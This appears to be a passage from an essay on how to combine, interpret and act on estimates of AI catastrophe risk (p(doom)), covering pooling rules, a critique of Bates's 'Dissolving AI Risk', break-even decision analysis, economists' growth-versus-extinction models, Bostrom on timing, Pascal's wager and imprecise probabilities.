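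In this scheme, Karnofsky's 10 to 90 percent is a claim about the range of reasonable opinion, which can properly be reported as a range. Someone who agreed with him could give a listener a usable estimate by saying, "My p(doom) for 2040 is 30%. I think sensible people could say anything from 5% to 60%, and I'd probably move by ten points if I saw good evidence on how hard alignment is."

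## Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of doom by 2040 at 1% and another at 90%. Each thinks the other is badly wrong, and their estimates don't come with weights, whereas a person torn between two values can at least say how much weight each deserves. Statisticians use pooling rules to combine several people's probabilities into one. For this pair, the highest answer from the common rules is nearly five times the lowest.

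### Four pooling rules

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The median is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the middle two. The geometric mean of $n$ probabilities is the $n$th root of their product. The geometric mean of odds does the same with odds, and the result then has to go back into a probability $p$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

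Probabilities of 1% and 90% are odds of 1:99 and 9:1. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of their product, 1/11, or about 0.30. Odds of 0.30 to 1 are a probability of 23.2%.

| Rule | 1% and 90% | 10% and 90% | 1%, 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 45.5% | 50% | 33.7% |
| Median | 45.5% | 50% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 9.5% | 30% | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% | 50% | 17.8% |

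The geometric mean of probabilities is more or less unusable because it can give probabilities of doom and survival that don't add up to 100%. For estimates of 10% and 90%, it gives 30% for doom and 30% for survival. Scaling these up to total 100% gives the same result as the geometric mean of odds.

In the middle column, the other three rules all give 50%, as they would for two people who both said 50%. Those two people would agree that the outcome is highly uncertain, whereas the people at 10% and 90% are confident of opposite outcomes. Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should publish the separate estimates with it.

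### When to average probabilities

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. The estimates are then rival hypotheses about the chance, and the law of total probability applies, as it did to the bag of balls. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of one expert who says 10% and another who says 1%, when you have no reason to favor either. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

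Using the lower figure, the geometric mean of odds, can lead someone to turn down a bet that makes money on average. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and someone who trusted it would expect to lose $11 on average and turn the bet down.

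The philosopher Toby Ord makes this objection with more extreme numbers. If one of two experts gives a 10% chance of winning a very large prize, the chance is worth a lot however low the other expert's estimate is. Under the geometric mean of odds, an expert who says zero makes it worthless, whatever the prize. This matters for p(doom) because some AI researchers answer 0%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the lowest 5% of answers were 0%, so the geometric mean of the odds from all 1,321 people who answered the general question would give exactly 0%.

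Even the arithmetic mean gives the wrong answer unless each estimate is first converted to a probability of doom by 2040. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk at 10% and another at 0.1%. Over fourteen years, those become 77% and 1.4%, which average 39%. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 5.05%, which becomes 52% over fourteen years. The 52% figure is too high because it doesn't reflect that each year we survive is evidence for the lower estimate.

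### When to average odds

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for pooling forecasts. His first argument is its track record. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. A test on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions had the same result, with Brier scores of 0.130 for averaged odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three scores by more than switching rules did. None of these questions involved extinction, but the results are better evidence than there is for most arguments about p(doom).

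Sevilla also thinks that taking the arithmetic mean discards what a well-informed person knows. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider says 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider instead says 1 in 10,000, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the insider really knows something. Ord objects to the same sensitivity in a case where the expert with the extreme estimate may simply have made a mistake.

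Taking the geometric mean of odds is externally Bayesian, which means that a group gets the same answer whether its members pool their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the advisers at 1% and 90% see evidence that they agree is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Updating each adviser's estimate and then averaging the odds gives 47.5%, and so does updating the pooled estimate of 23.2%. With arithmetic averaging of probabilities, updating the advisers first gives 49.7%, but updating the pooled estimate of 45.5% gives 71.5%.

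The arithmetic mean can still be defended, because the gap comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence arrives. The adviser at 90% gave that evidence a higher probability than the adviser at 1% did, so seeing it should also raise your trust in her. If you raise her weight from 50% to about 73%, averaging the updated probabilities gives 71.5% too. External Bayesianity is desirable only if the evidence shouldn't change how much you trust each adviser.

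The arithmetic mean has the formal advantage that its result doesn't depend on how finely you divide the outcomes. Suppose one person gives 40% to extinction, 10% to disempowerment with survivors and 50% to neither, and another gives 10%, 40% and 50%. Both have a p(doom) of 50%, and so does their arithmetic mean. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives 22%, 22% and 56%, which lowers p(doom) to 44% even though both people put it at 50%.

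The best way to average the estimates depends on why people disagree. If they hold different pieces of evidence and have each weighed everything they know, Sevilla's default, the geometric mean of odds, is sensible. If they start from incompatible theories, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is better, and Sevilla accepts this for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The disagreement about doom looks more like the second case, because Yudkowsky and LeCun have access to much the same papers and differ mostly in how they think advanced AI will behave.

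### Pushing the pooled figure further

When people hold independent evidence, the right answer may lie outside the range of their estimates. Suppose two people both start at 10%, or odds of 1:9. Each then learns a different fact that triples the odds, so each now says 25%. Someone who knew both facts would triple the odds twice and reach 1:1, or 50%, but every rule in the table gives 25%.

The usual correction, called extremising, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which moves any probability away from 50% towards 0% or 100%. Here it would make the estimate worse by lowering it, because 25% is below 50%. The correction should instead move the estimate away from the prior, the probability the forecasters started with. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) analyse a rule that averages the forecasts and then moves the average away from the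 prior by a constant factor. They prove that this rule has a better worst-case guarantee than is possible without knowing the prior, provided that each extra expert adds less information than the one before.

That condition can fail, as Ord shows with a card game. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. After looking at their own cards, the first two players each say the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, so the third player must have it, and the correct answer is 100%. No formula could derive this from the two 50% estimates alone.

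Forecasters don't agree on a starting point for p(doom). Sevilla adapted Neyman and Roughgarden's result to odds, using a factor that pushes the pooled estimate away from the starting point and approaches about 1.73 for large groups. Applied to a pooled estimate of 10%, that factor gives about 2% if the forecasters started from 50%, and about 39% if they started from 1%. People who worry about AI have also tended to read the same books and talk to one another, so their evidence is far from independent. It's safer not to adjust the pooled figure.

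### "Dissolving" AI risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making body, offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. It put the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15%, assuming somebody builds AGI, and treated a figure like 3% as low enough to change its plans. Alex Bates, a health economist, entered *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, whose headline estimate was 1.6%.

Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain of premises to assume AGI exists, then asked 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten (Scott Alexander's blog), LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for a probability on each of six steps. Fourteen called themselves at least marginal experts. Averaging the odds for each step and multiplying the results gave 18.7%. The same people's direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

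He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, and then it multiplies the six answers. Bates ran this 5,000 times and treated each result as the risk in a world we might live in. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds was 1.6%.

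The results bunch at the low end because the probabilities are multiplied, so a high answer at one step can't make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise the total. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, and that single estimates such as the mean hide this.

Commenters objected that averaging probabilities is different from averaging numbers of legs. An average of 1.97 legs describes nobody, but if you are unsure whether a risk is 3% or 33%, with equal weight on each, your risk is 18%. The Fermi paradox concerns a *count* of civilisations, and the average count can be huge even if there is a good chance that there are none. Bates's simulation averages probabilities of doom, so the probability to use in a decision is the arithmetic mean, which was 9.65%, well above the Fund's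 3%.

One commenter checked the 1.6% estimate without relying on any theory of pooling. About 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Even if every other world had no risk, the chance of doom would be at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%. So if Bates's distribution is right, 1.6% is too low.

The simulation also can't lower the arithmetic mean, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Multiplying the average answers to each step gives 9.74%, close to the 9.65% from 5,000 runs (the small gap probably comes from missing answers). The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore reflects a change of method as well as the treatment of uncertainty. Bates admitted in the comments that changing method partway through his table was "a tiny bit naughty". He averaged odds within each step to get the first number and across whole worlds to get the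 second.

Another problem is that picking each step's answer from a different person assumes the answers are unrelated. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers together lowers the average to 2.6%, because nearly every simulated person combines answers from both. Bates conceded in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When he kept each person's answers together at a commenter's request, the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3%.

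| What to do with the 42 people's answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the steps, average the odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each person's steps together, average the odds | 2.3% |
| Shuffle the steps, average the probabilities | 9.65% |
| Keep each person's steps together, average the probabilities | 17.3% |
| Average the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ask for the overall risk directly, average the odds | 23.2% |

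Bates argued that the correlations between answers were mostly modest, and that shuffling might be an improvement if the correlations came from people's general optimism or pessimism rather than from facts about AI. But the steps plausibly share causes, such as how hard alignment is, and a person who answers all six can allow for that. The 17.3% is a better reading of this survey than the 9.65%, and both are better than the 1.6%. Almost all respondents put the risk above 1.6%, and that figure depended heavily on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates dropped the lowest tenth.

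Bates could fairly reply that he mainly wanted funders to find out whether we live in a dangerous world or a safe one, and that the headline was secondary. He compared them to someone buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. If a bad electrician wired some of the houses on the street, the true risk might be 50% for those and 1% for the rest, so the buyer should ask who did the wiring. That is good advice, and a buyer could follow it. But Bates's worlds are combinations of strangers' survey answers, and nobody could find out which combination we live in.

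### The humble cosmologist

The arithmetic mean can also give awkward results. The blogger titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist for the chance that our universe is a simulation and that its owners will switch it off. The cosmologist says he has no idea. Pressed for numbers, he says the probability is above $10^{-100}$ and spreads his belief evenly over the orders of magnitude, with 1% between $10^{-100}$ and $10^{-99}$, and so on up to 1% between a tenth and one. His median is $10^{-50}$, but his mean is about 1 in 230, which the newspaper reports as a renowned cosmologist's estimate of the risk.

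The newspaper's arithmetic is correct. The mean of his distribution is 0.43%, and nine tenths of that comes from the top slice, to which he gave only 1% of the weight. Averaging the odds would give something near his median, which is too low to be his probability. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk exceeds 10%, he must put the overall risk above 0.1%.

titotal finds this hard to accept. If the cosmologist could remove the risk with a machine that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe, the mean would tell him to switch it on, and titotal would refuse. The worry is that averaging favours whatever nobody can disprove. Astronomers can largely rule out a world where giant asteroids hit us often, so the mean for asteroids is tiny, while a threat that leaves no evidence keeps its 1%.

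A reader replied that the fault lies in the cosmologist's distribution, not in averaging it, and this seems right. He chose the lower limit of $10^{-100}$ arbitrarily, so it didn't express a belief, but it affected the answer. A limit of $10^{-10}$ would have given 1 in 23, and $10^{-1000}$ would have given 1 in 2,300. He also gave 1% to a serious risk because it fit the pattern, without asking whether he believed it.

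People make less extreme versions of this mistake about AI. titotal also describes Harriet, who gives 5% to a theory in which doom is almost certain, 70% to one in which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one in which it is practically impossible. Her p(doom) is 5.7%, and 5 points of it come from the first theory. If she moves three points of weight from that theory to the second, her p(doom) falls to about 2.7%. Refining her opinion of the moderate theory can affect the total much less. If she gave the first theory 5% out of politeness to people she thinks are wrong, most of her p(doom) doesn't reflect what she believes.

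### Deferring to other people

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% already combines his own view, which is over 50%, with other people's, but he hasn't said how he combines them. Suppose his own view is 50% and he takes everyone else's to be 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023. To reach 15%, he would have to give his own view a weight of 22% if he averages probabilities, or 41% if he takes the geometric mean of the odds.

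Deferring like this can be rational. If well-informed people study the same arguments and reach much lower estimates, that is evidence of a mistake Hinton can't see. Their disagreement is weaker evidence if they haven't studied the arguments, and few of the surveyed researchers had thought much about the subject. He might reasonably give more weight to one sceptic who has studied the arguments than to a hundred respondents who haven't.

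Hinton's 15% already takes into account the survey, or something like it, so a reader who averages it with the survey's 5% to get 10% counts the survey twice. Averaging his own estimate of 50% with the 5% gives 27.5%. The reader may well think one man deserves less than half the weight, but can then choose the weight knowing that the survey is counted only once.

Deference can hide what a whole profession thinks. If ten researchers each privately believe the risk is 50% but suppose that the others believe 5%, they might all report 15% out of modesty. A journalist could then write that experts put the risk at 15%, and the next ten researchers might adjust towards that figure.

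Shared sources cause double counting even when nobody consciously defers to anyone else. If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging twenty estimates improves accuracy only about as much as averaging two independent ones. This may be roughly the situation with twenty people who all learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's essays, or twenty who all learned to dismiss it from the same colleague.

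It therefore helps to ask people for two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one adjusted for everybody else's. They should bet on the adjusted estimate, but the unadjusted one is better for pooling. Robins published both, and anyone whose average already includes the superforecasters' figure should add his 42.22%, because his 17.42% already takes that figure into account.

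## Using the number in a decision

How precise a p(doom) has to be depends on what it's for. A range of 10 to 90 percent was precise enough for Leike and Wiblin's daily work, but it may not be for a government deciding whether to allow superhuman AI.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a government can let companies build superhuman AI or hold them back. If it lets them proceed, the world gains 20 units of value without doom and loses 100 with it. Holding back is worth 0 and removes the risk. If $p$ is the probability of doom given that the companies proceed, then proceeding is worth

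$$20(1-p)-100p=20-120p$$

This is zero when $p$ is 1/6, or about 16.7%. At this break-even probability, the two choices are equally good. The government should proceed if $p$ is lower and hold back if it is higher.

Someone whose range is 20 to 90 percent doesn't need an average here. Proceeding is worth −4 at 20% and −88 at 90%, so holding back is better throughout. A range of 10 to 90 percent doesn't settle the choice, because proceeding is worth +8 at 10%. The mean then decides, since each extra point of risk reduces the value by the same amount. With three quarters of the weight on 10% and one quarter on 90%, the mean is 30% and proceeding is worth −16. To favour proceeding, a person would have to give the 90% case less than a twelfth of the weight. (Someone who refuses to give weights needs another rule, such as picking the option with the least bad worst case.)

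It therefore makes sense to work out the break-even probability before refining p(doom). If all the figures you find plausible are on the same side of it, a more precise estimate won't change this decision, though it might change another. Someone whose range is 10 to 90 percent may know enough to fund safety research but not enough to support a ban.

The payoffs above are invented, and the answer depends on them. If doom costs 1,000 units, the break-even falls to about 2%. If holding back leaves a 10% chance of doom, perhaps because another country builds the AI anyway, then holding back is worth −10 and the break-even rises to 25%.

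The probability in the formula also has no deadline. The invented forecast that gave 13.7% for 2040 assumed a 30% risk once dangerous AI arrives. With 13.7% in the formula, proceeding is worth about +3.6, but with 30% it is worth −16. The 2040 figure is lower because the AI might arrive too late to cause doom by then, or the deaths might come after 2040, and neither delay is a reason to build the AI.

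### The change in risk

Few policies remove the whole risk. For the rest, what matters is how much they change it. If a policy reduces the probability of doom by $\Delta p$, doom would cost $L$ compared with survival, and the policy costs $c$, then it is worth adopting when

$$\Delta p \times L > c$$

In the example, $L$ is 120 units, the difference between +20 and −100. If companies will proceed whatever the government does, a safety programme that removes one percentage point of risk is worth 1.2 units, whether the risk falls from 11% to 10% or from 81% to 80%.

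This is how Gowers could join the advisory panel of a mathematical safety institute while admitting that he didn't know how worried to be. His figure of over eight million expected lives saved by a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the same whether the total risk is 5% or 50%. If the institute spent $100 million, that would be about $12 per expected life. Even if its effect were a thousand times smaller, the cost would be about $12,000 per expected life, far below the $10 million or more at which American government agencies routinely value a life. But the conclusion depends on Gowers's supposition that mathematicians can achieve the 0.1-point reduction, for which he gives no evidence.

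The level of risk still limits how much a policy can reduce it. A risk of 0.05% can't fall by 0.1 percentage points. And if a policy removes a tenth of the risk, the reduction is three percentage points for someone who estimates the risk at 30%, but only 0.1 points for someone who estimates it at 1%.

One objection to estimating such changes is that AI has no clear "no mitigation" baseline. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits us if nobody intervenes, then compare it with the chance after a deflection mission. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make it controllable partly because customers want products that do as they're told, so it is hard to say where ordinary product development stops and mitigation starts. Paul Christiano had this problem when he estimated a 50% chance of takeover with no effort to prevent it.

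The objection counts against any single figure for "unmitigated" risk, but a decision depends instead on comparing two futures, such as one with a particular treaty and one without, with companies behaving in each as we'd expect them to. That comparison is still difficult. Suppose someone estimates a 20% risk without the treaty and 18% with it. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated and could be five percentage points each, it isn't clear that the treaty helps. Errors that affect both estimates, such as a mistake about how hard alignment is, matter less because they mostly cancel out. Some policies might also increase the risk, since a pause in one country could let a less careful country take the lead.

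### What finding out more is worth

In the example, proceeding is worth −40 both to a person who puts equal weight on 10% and 90% and to a person who is certain that the chance is 50%. Both should hold back if they have to choose now, but they should value research differently.

Suppose the first person could learn which figure is right before choosing. Half the time she would learn that it's 10%, proceed and expect to gain 8 units, and half the time she would learn that it's 90% and hold back, gaining nothing. Her expected gain rises from 0 to 4 units, so the information is worth 4 units to her. The second person has nothing to learn about the probability, so the same research is worth nothing to him. Delay is worthwhile for her if it brings the answer and she loses less than 4 units by waiting.

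A wide range makes research valuable only if the answer could change the decision. With equal weights on 20% and 90%, learning which figure is right is worth nothing, since both favour holding back. Research is worth most to someone whose mean is exactly at the break-even. Weights of 11/12 on 10% and 1/12 on 90% give such a mean, and perfect information is then worth about 7.3 units.

Real research is less conclusive than this. If a safety test gives the right answer 80% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the first person's mean from 50% to 26%. She would still hold back, so the test has no value for her decision. A reassuring result from a test that is right 95% of the time would lower her mean to 14%. She would then proceed and expect to gain 3.2 units. Half of the results would be reassuring, so the test is worth 1.6 units.

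Waiting also has an advantage over proceeding, because a government that waits can usually change its mind later. The economist Jones cites a 2024 paper in which Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible, as extinction would be. Delay is less attractive if building and using an AI is the only way to learn how dangerous it is, because the research then carries some of the risk.

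### Growth against extinction

Economists have tried to replace the invented payoffs with more realistic ones. *The AI Dilemma* (2024), by Charles Jones of Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, explains a simple version in which AI brings a 1% chance each year of ending the world. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing (logarithmic utility), they would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold increase in consumption.

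With growth of 10% a year, each year of AI adds about 0.1 units of wellbeing but carries a 1% chance of extinction, which is an expected loss of 1% of all wellbeing. The gamble remains worthwhile until people have 10 units, when the expected loss is also 0.1. If life today is worth 6 units, people should continue until they have gained another 4. That takes 40 years and multiplies consumption by about 55, and the yearly risks add up to a 33% chance of extinction.

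The willingness to gamble comes mostly from measuring wellbeing on a logarithmic scale. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, which is 1 for the logarithmic scale. When the coefficient is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, so growth soon stops adding much. With a coefficient of 3 and everything else unchanged, people should stop after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2%. In slides from November, Jones (2025) puts the acceptable risk at around 2% for coefficients of 2 or 3, compared with 33% for the logarithmic scale.

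The comparison also depends on what happens without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post, adds economic growth from other sources to Jones's model and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. People gain less from AI if they will get richer without it.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world where AI takes over all major decisions with one where humans keep control. They think very fast growth requires the takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. In their comparison, growth is 1.75% a year without a takeover and 30% with a safe one, and everyone dies at once if the AI is misaligned. With future wellbeing discounted by 3% a year, the break-even risks are as follows.

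| Coefficient of risk aversion | Break-even p(doom), given a takeover |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

They prefer 1.5, which fits most estimates of how individuals behave, and conclude that society should allow the takeover only if p(doom) is below 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper says 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion give 0.28%.) If extinction is certain but delayed, the growth is worth it only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover.

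The 0.28% break-even depends heavily on how well off people are assumed to be now. The formula measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and the results in the table fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks like today's consumption in dollars with the minimum set at one dollar. At that level, people with a coefficient of 1.5 already have 99.5% of the highest possible wellbeing, so no amount of growth could justify much risk. If today's consumption were only 100 times the minimum, they would have 90%, and the break-even would be about 6%. That is still below the bottom of a 10 to 90 percent range, but much closer to it.

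The published break-even is 45% with a coefficient of 1 (the logarithmic scale) and 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5. These differ by a factor of about 160, while the ends of a 10 to 90 percent range for p(doom) differ by a factor of nine. Someone who accepts the 0.28% figure can decide against the takeover without narrowing the range, because all of it is above the break-even. On the logarithmic scale, the break-even falls inside the range, and a person whose mean is 30% should accept the gamble. Two people with the same p(doom) can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much extra wealth is worth.

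### How much to spend on safety

If AI development is going ahead anyway, society has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner find that even people who value consumption on a logarithmic scale would give up 87.5% of it every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because the economy in this scenario grows by 30% a year, so living on an eighth of their income would put them about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

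*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses figures from today's economy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The calculation excludes the value of future generations.

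How much society should spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. When he varies the assumptions over ten million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them.

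These results in the March 2025 version don't fit the $10 million value of life. With Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at that value of life. The mismatch seems to arise because the formula measures the value of life in single years of income but the cost of spending in ten-year periods. If both use the same unit, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero, and spending is worthwhile only once the risk reaches about 2.4%.

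The corrected calculation still supports enormous spending at the risk estimates common in the debate about doom. For a 10% risk over the decade, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which is the figure Jones gives for a 1% risk. Spending that much would reduce the risk by 3.3 percentage points, a reduction worth about $333,000 per person. But his assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk are guesses, and he told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

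### Bostrom on when to build it

Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI also reduces mortality. Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this idea further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is old age and disease. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 445* that Bostrom answers Soares and Yudkowsky by pointing out that one could equally say that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies.

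Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting stance. Suppose they have 40 more years each on average without superintelligence and 1,000 with a safe one. If every year counts equally, the break-even probability of doom is 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years is worth 40 years. If later years count for less, so that the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, the break-even is 80%. (These are invented figures, but they show why Bostrom finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.)

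Even if the break-even is high, waiting to build superintelligence might be better than building it immediately, because people might use the time to make it safer. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of those alive. If superintelligence would have saved them, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by roughly 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for the people alive now. That might be easy early in a safety programme but impossible later. For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Researchers would then have the actual system to study during the pause, which is presumably when they would learn most.

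In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is narrower. He says in a note at the start of the forum version that he set aside the question of what timing would minimise existential risk, and that other important factors would affect the best choice overall. He also appears to have written a reply in the comments saying that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one.

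The decision depends heavily on how much future generations count. If they count as much as people alive now, extinction would take away far more than one generation's remaining years, and even a tiny reduction in risk can justify delaying superintelligence by a year. The case for haste is also weaker if medicine is likely to extend lives considerably without superintelligence.

### Pascal's wager

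Critics compare arguments about AI doom that count future generations to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that because heaven is infinitely good, even a small chance that God exists makes it worth living as a believer. The critics say that arguments about AI doom likewise multiply a made-up probability by a loss so large that the probability hardly matters.

The original example shows what happens. If doom costs $L$ units instead of 100, the break-even probability is $20/(20+L)$.

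| Loss from doom | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 16.7% |
| 2,000 | 1% |
| 20 million | one in a million |
| Unlimited | 0 |

If extinction is an unlimited loss, any probability of it above zero would rule out proceeding if holding back carried no such risk. But holding back also has some tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps because we would then lack the technology to stop a pandemic. Both options therefore have an unlimited expected loss, and we can't rank them by it. Unlimited gains also cause problems. In the first row of Growiec and Prettner's results, growth makes the future infinitely valuable, so their planner would accept a 99.9% chance of killing everyone. With a much lower discount rate, both futures are infinitely valuable, and Growiec and Prettner mark the comparison "not defined".

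The objection is strong against someone who puts the risk at one in a million and relies on the loss of trillions of future lives, but much weaker against someone who puts it at 10%. At $10 million per life, eliminating a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million to each person alive today, even without counting future people, while eliminating a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify large sacrifices at 10% but only small ones at one in a million. Sometimes it justifies no spending at all, as in Jones's model at a risk of 0.1%.

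In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should rely on standard cost-benefit analysis rather than longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the far future. Longtermism implies that society should reduce existential risk even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments can't base policy on such an argument and don't need to, because cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

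A 10% p(doom) doesn't fully answer the objection, because a particular action may have only a tiny chance of preventing doom. Gowers's 0.1 percentage points is a one in a thousand chance that the institute makes the difference, which is well within the range of risks that safety regulators deal with. A single donor might change the probability by one in a billion. A million such contributions would add up to Gowers's 0.1 points, and each would save about eight expected lives, even though one alone looks Pascalian. This calculation works only if there is good reason to think the contributions reduce the risk. If a donor can't tell whether the work makes doom more or less likely, multiplying by eight billion lives increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

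## The case for keeping the range

Suppose a woman says her p(doom) is 10% to 90%, and a friend asks how likely she thinks each part of that range is. She says she doesn't know. She thinks the arguments she has read rule out anything below 10% or above 90%, but she finds nothing in them that favours one figure in between over another. She could make up weights and take the average, but the answer would depend on weights she doesn't believe in.

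The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley have all defended people in her position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) surveys the debate. In their view she has an imprecise credence, a belief state represented by a set of unweighted probabilities. The set is like a committee in which each member has a precise probability of doom and revises it in the usual way when evidence comes in. The woman believes only what all the members agree on. They agree that doom is likelier than rolling a double six, but not on whether it is likelier than a coin landing heads. If her friend asks whether doom is more likely than heads, less likely or equally likely, she won't accept any of those answers.

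Levi distinguished this from failing to know your own mind. Someone may have a definite credence but be bad at identifying it, in which case her range is a margin of error. Levi had in mind a person who knows her own beliefs perfectly well and has no single number, because she has judged that the evidence doesn't support one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, attacks this view, but first gives a good example in its favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste? A faster computer wouldn't help you answer, and you can't appeal to symmetry as you can with dice.

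A range can also follow from precise estimates. Suppose someone gives 60% to superhuman AI arriving by 2040 and 50% to nobody knowing how to align it by then, but has no idea how the two are related. For any two events $X$ and $Y$,

$$\max\{0,\,P(X)+P(Y)-1\}\le P(X\text{ and }Y)\le \min\{P(X),\,P(Y)\}$$

so the chance of both is somewhere between 10% and 50%. Multiplying gives 30%, but only by assuming that the events are independent, and she has no evidence that they are.

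### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard test of whether such ignorance should affect anybody's choices. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. You choose which colours win you a prize, then draw one marble.

| You win if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
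| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

When a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on blue or yellow than on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is likelier than blue, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both of its bets. Someone who averaged over the possible urns, treating blue and yellow alike, would give each colour a probability of a third and have no preference in either pair. The usual choices make sense if people care about the lowest chance of winning that each bet might give them. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue in the first pair, and 2/3 for blue or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow in the second.

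If these choices are reasonable, what someone should do depends partly on whether a 50% probability comes from a fair coin or from averaging over her ignorance. Resilience doesn't explain this, because a person who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer the bet with known chances, even though that estimate is more resilient.

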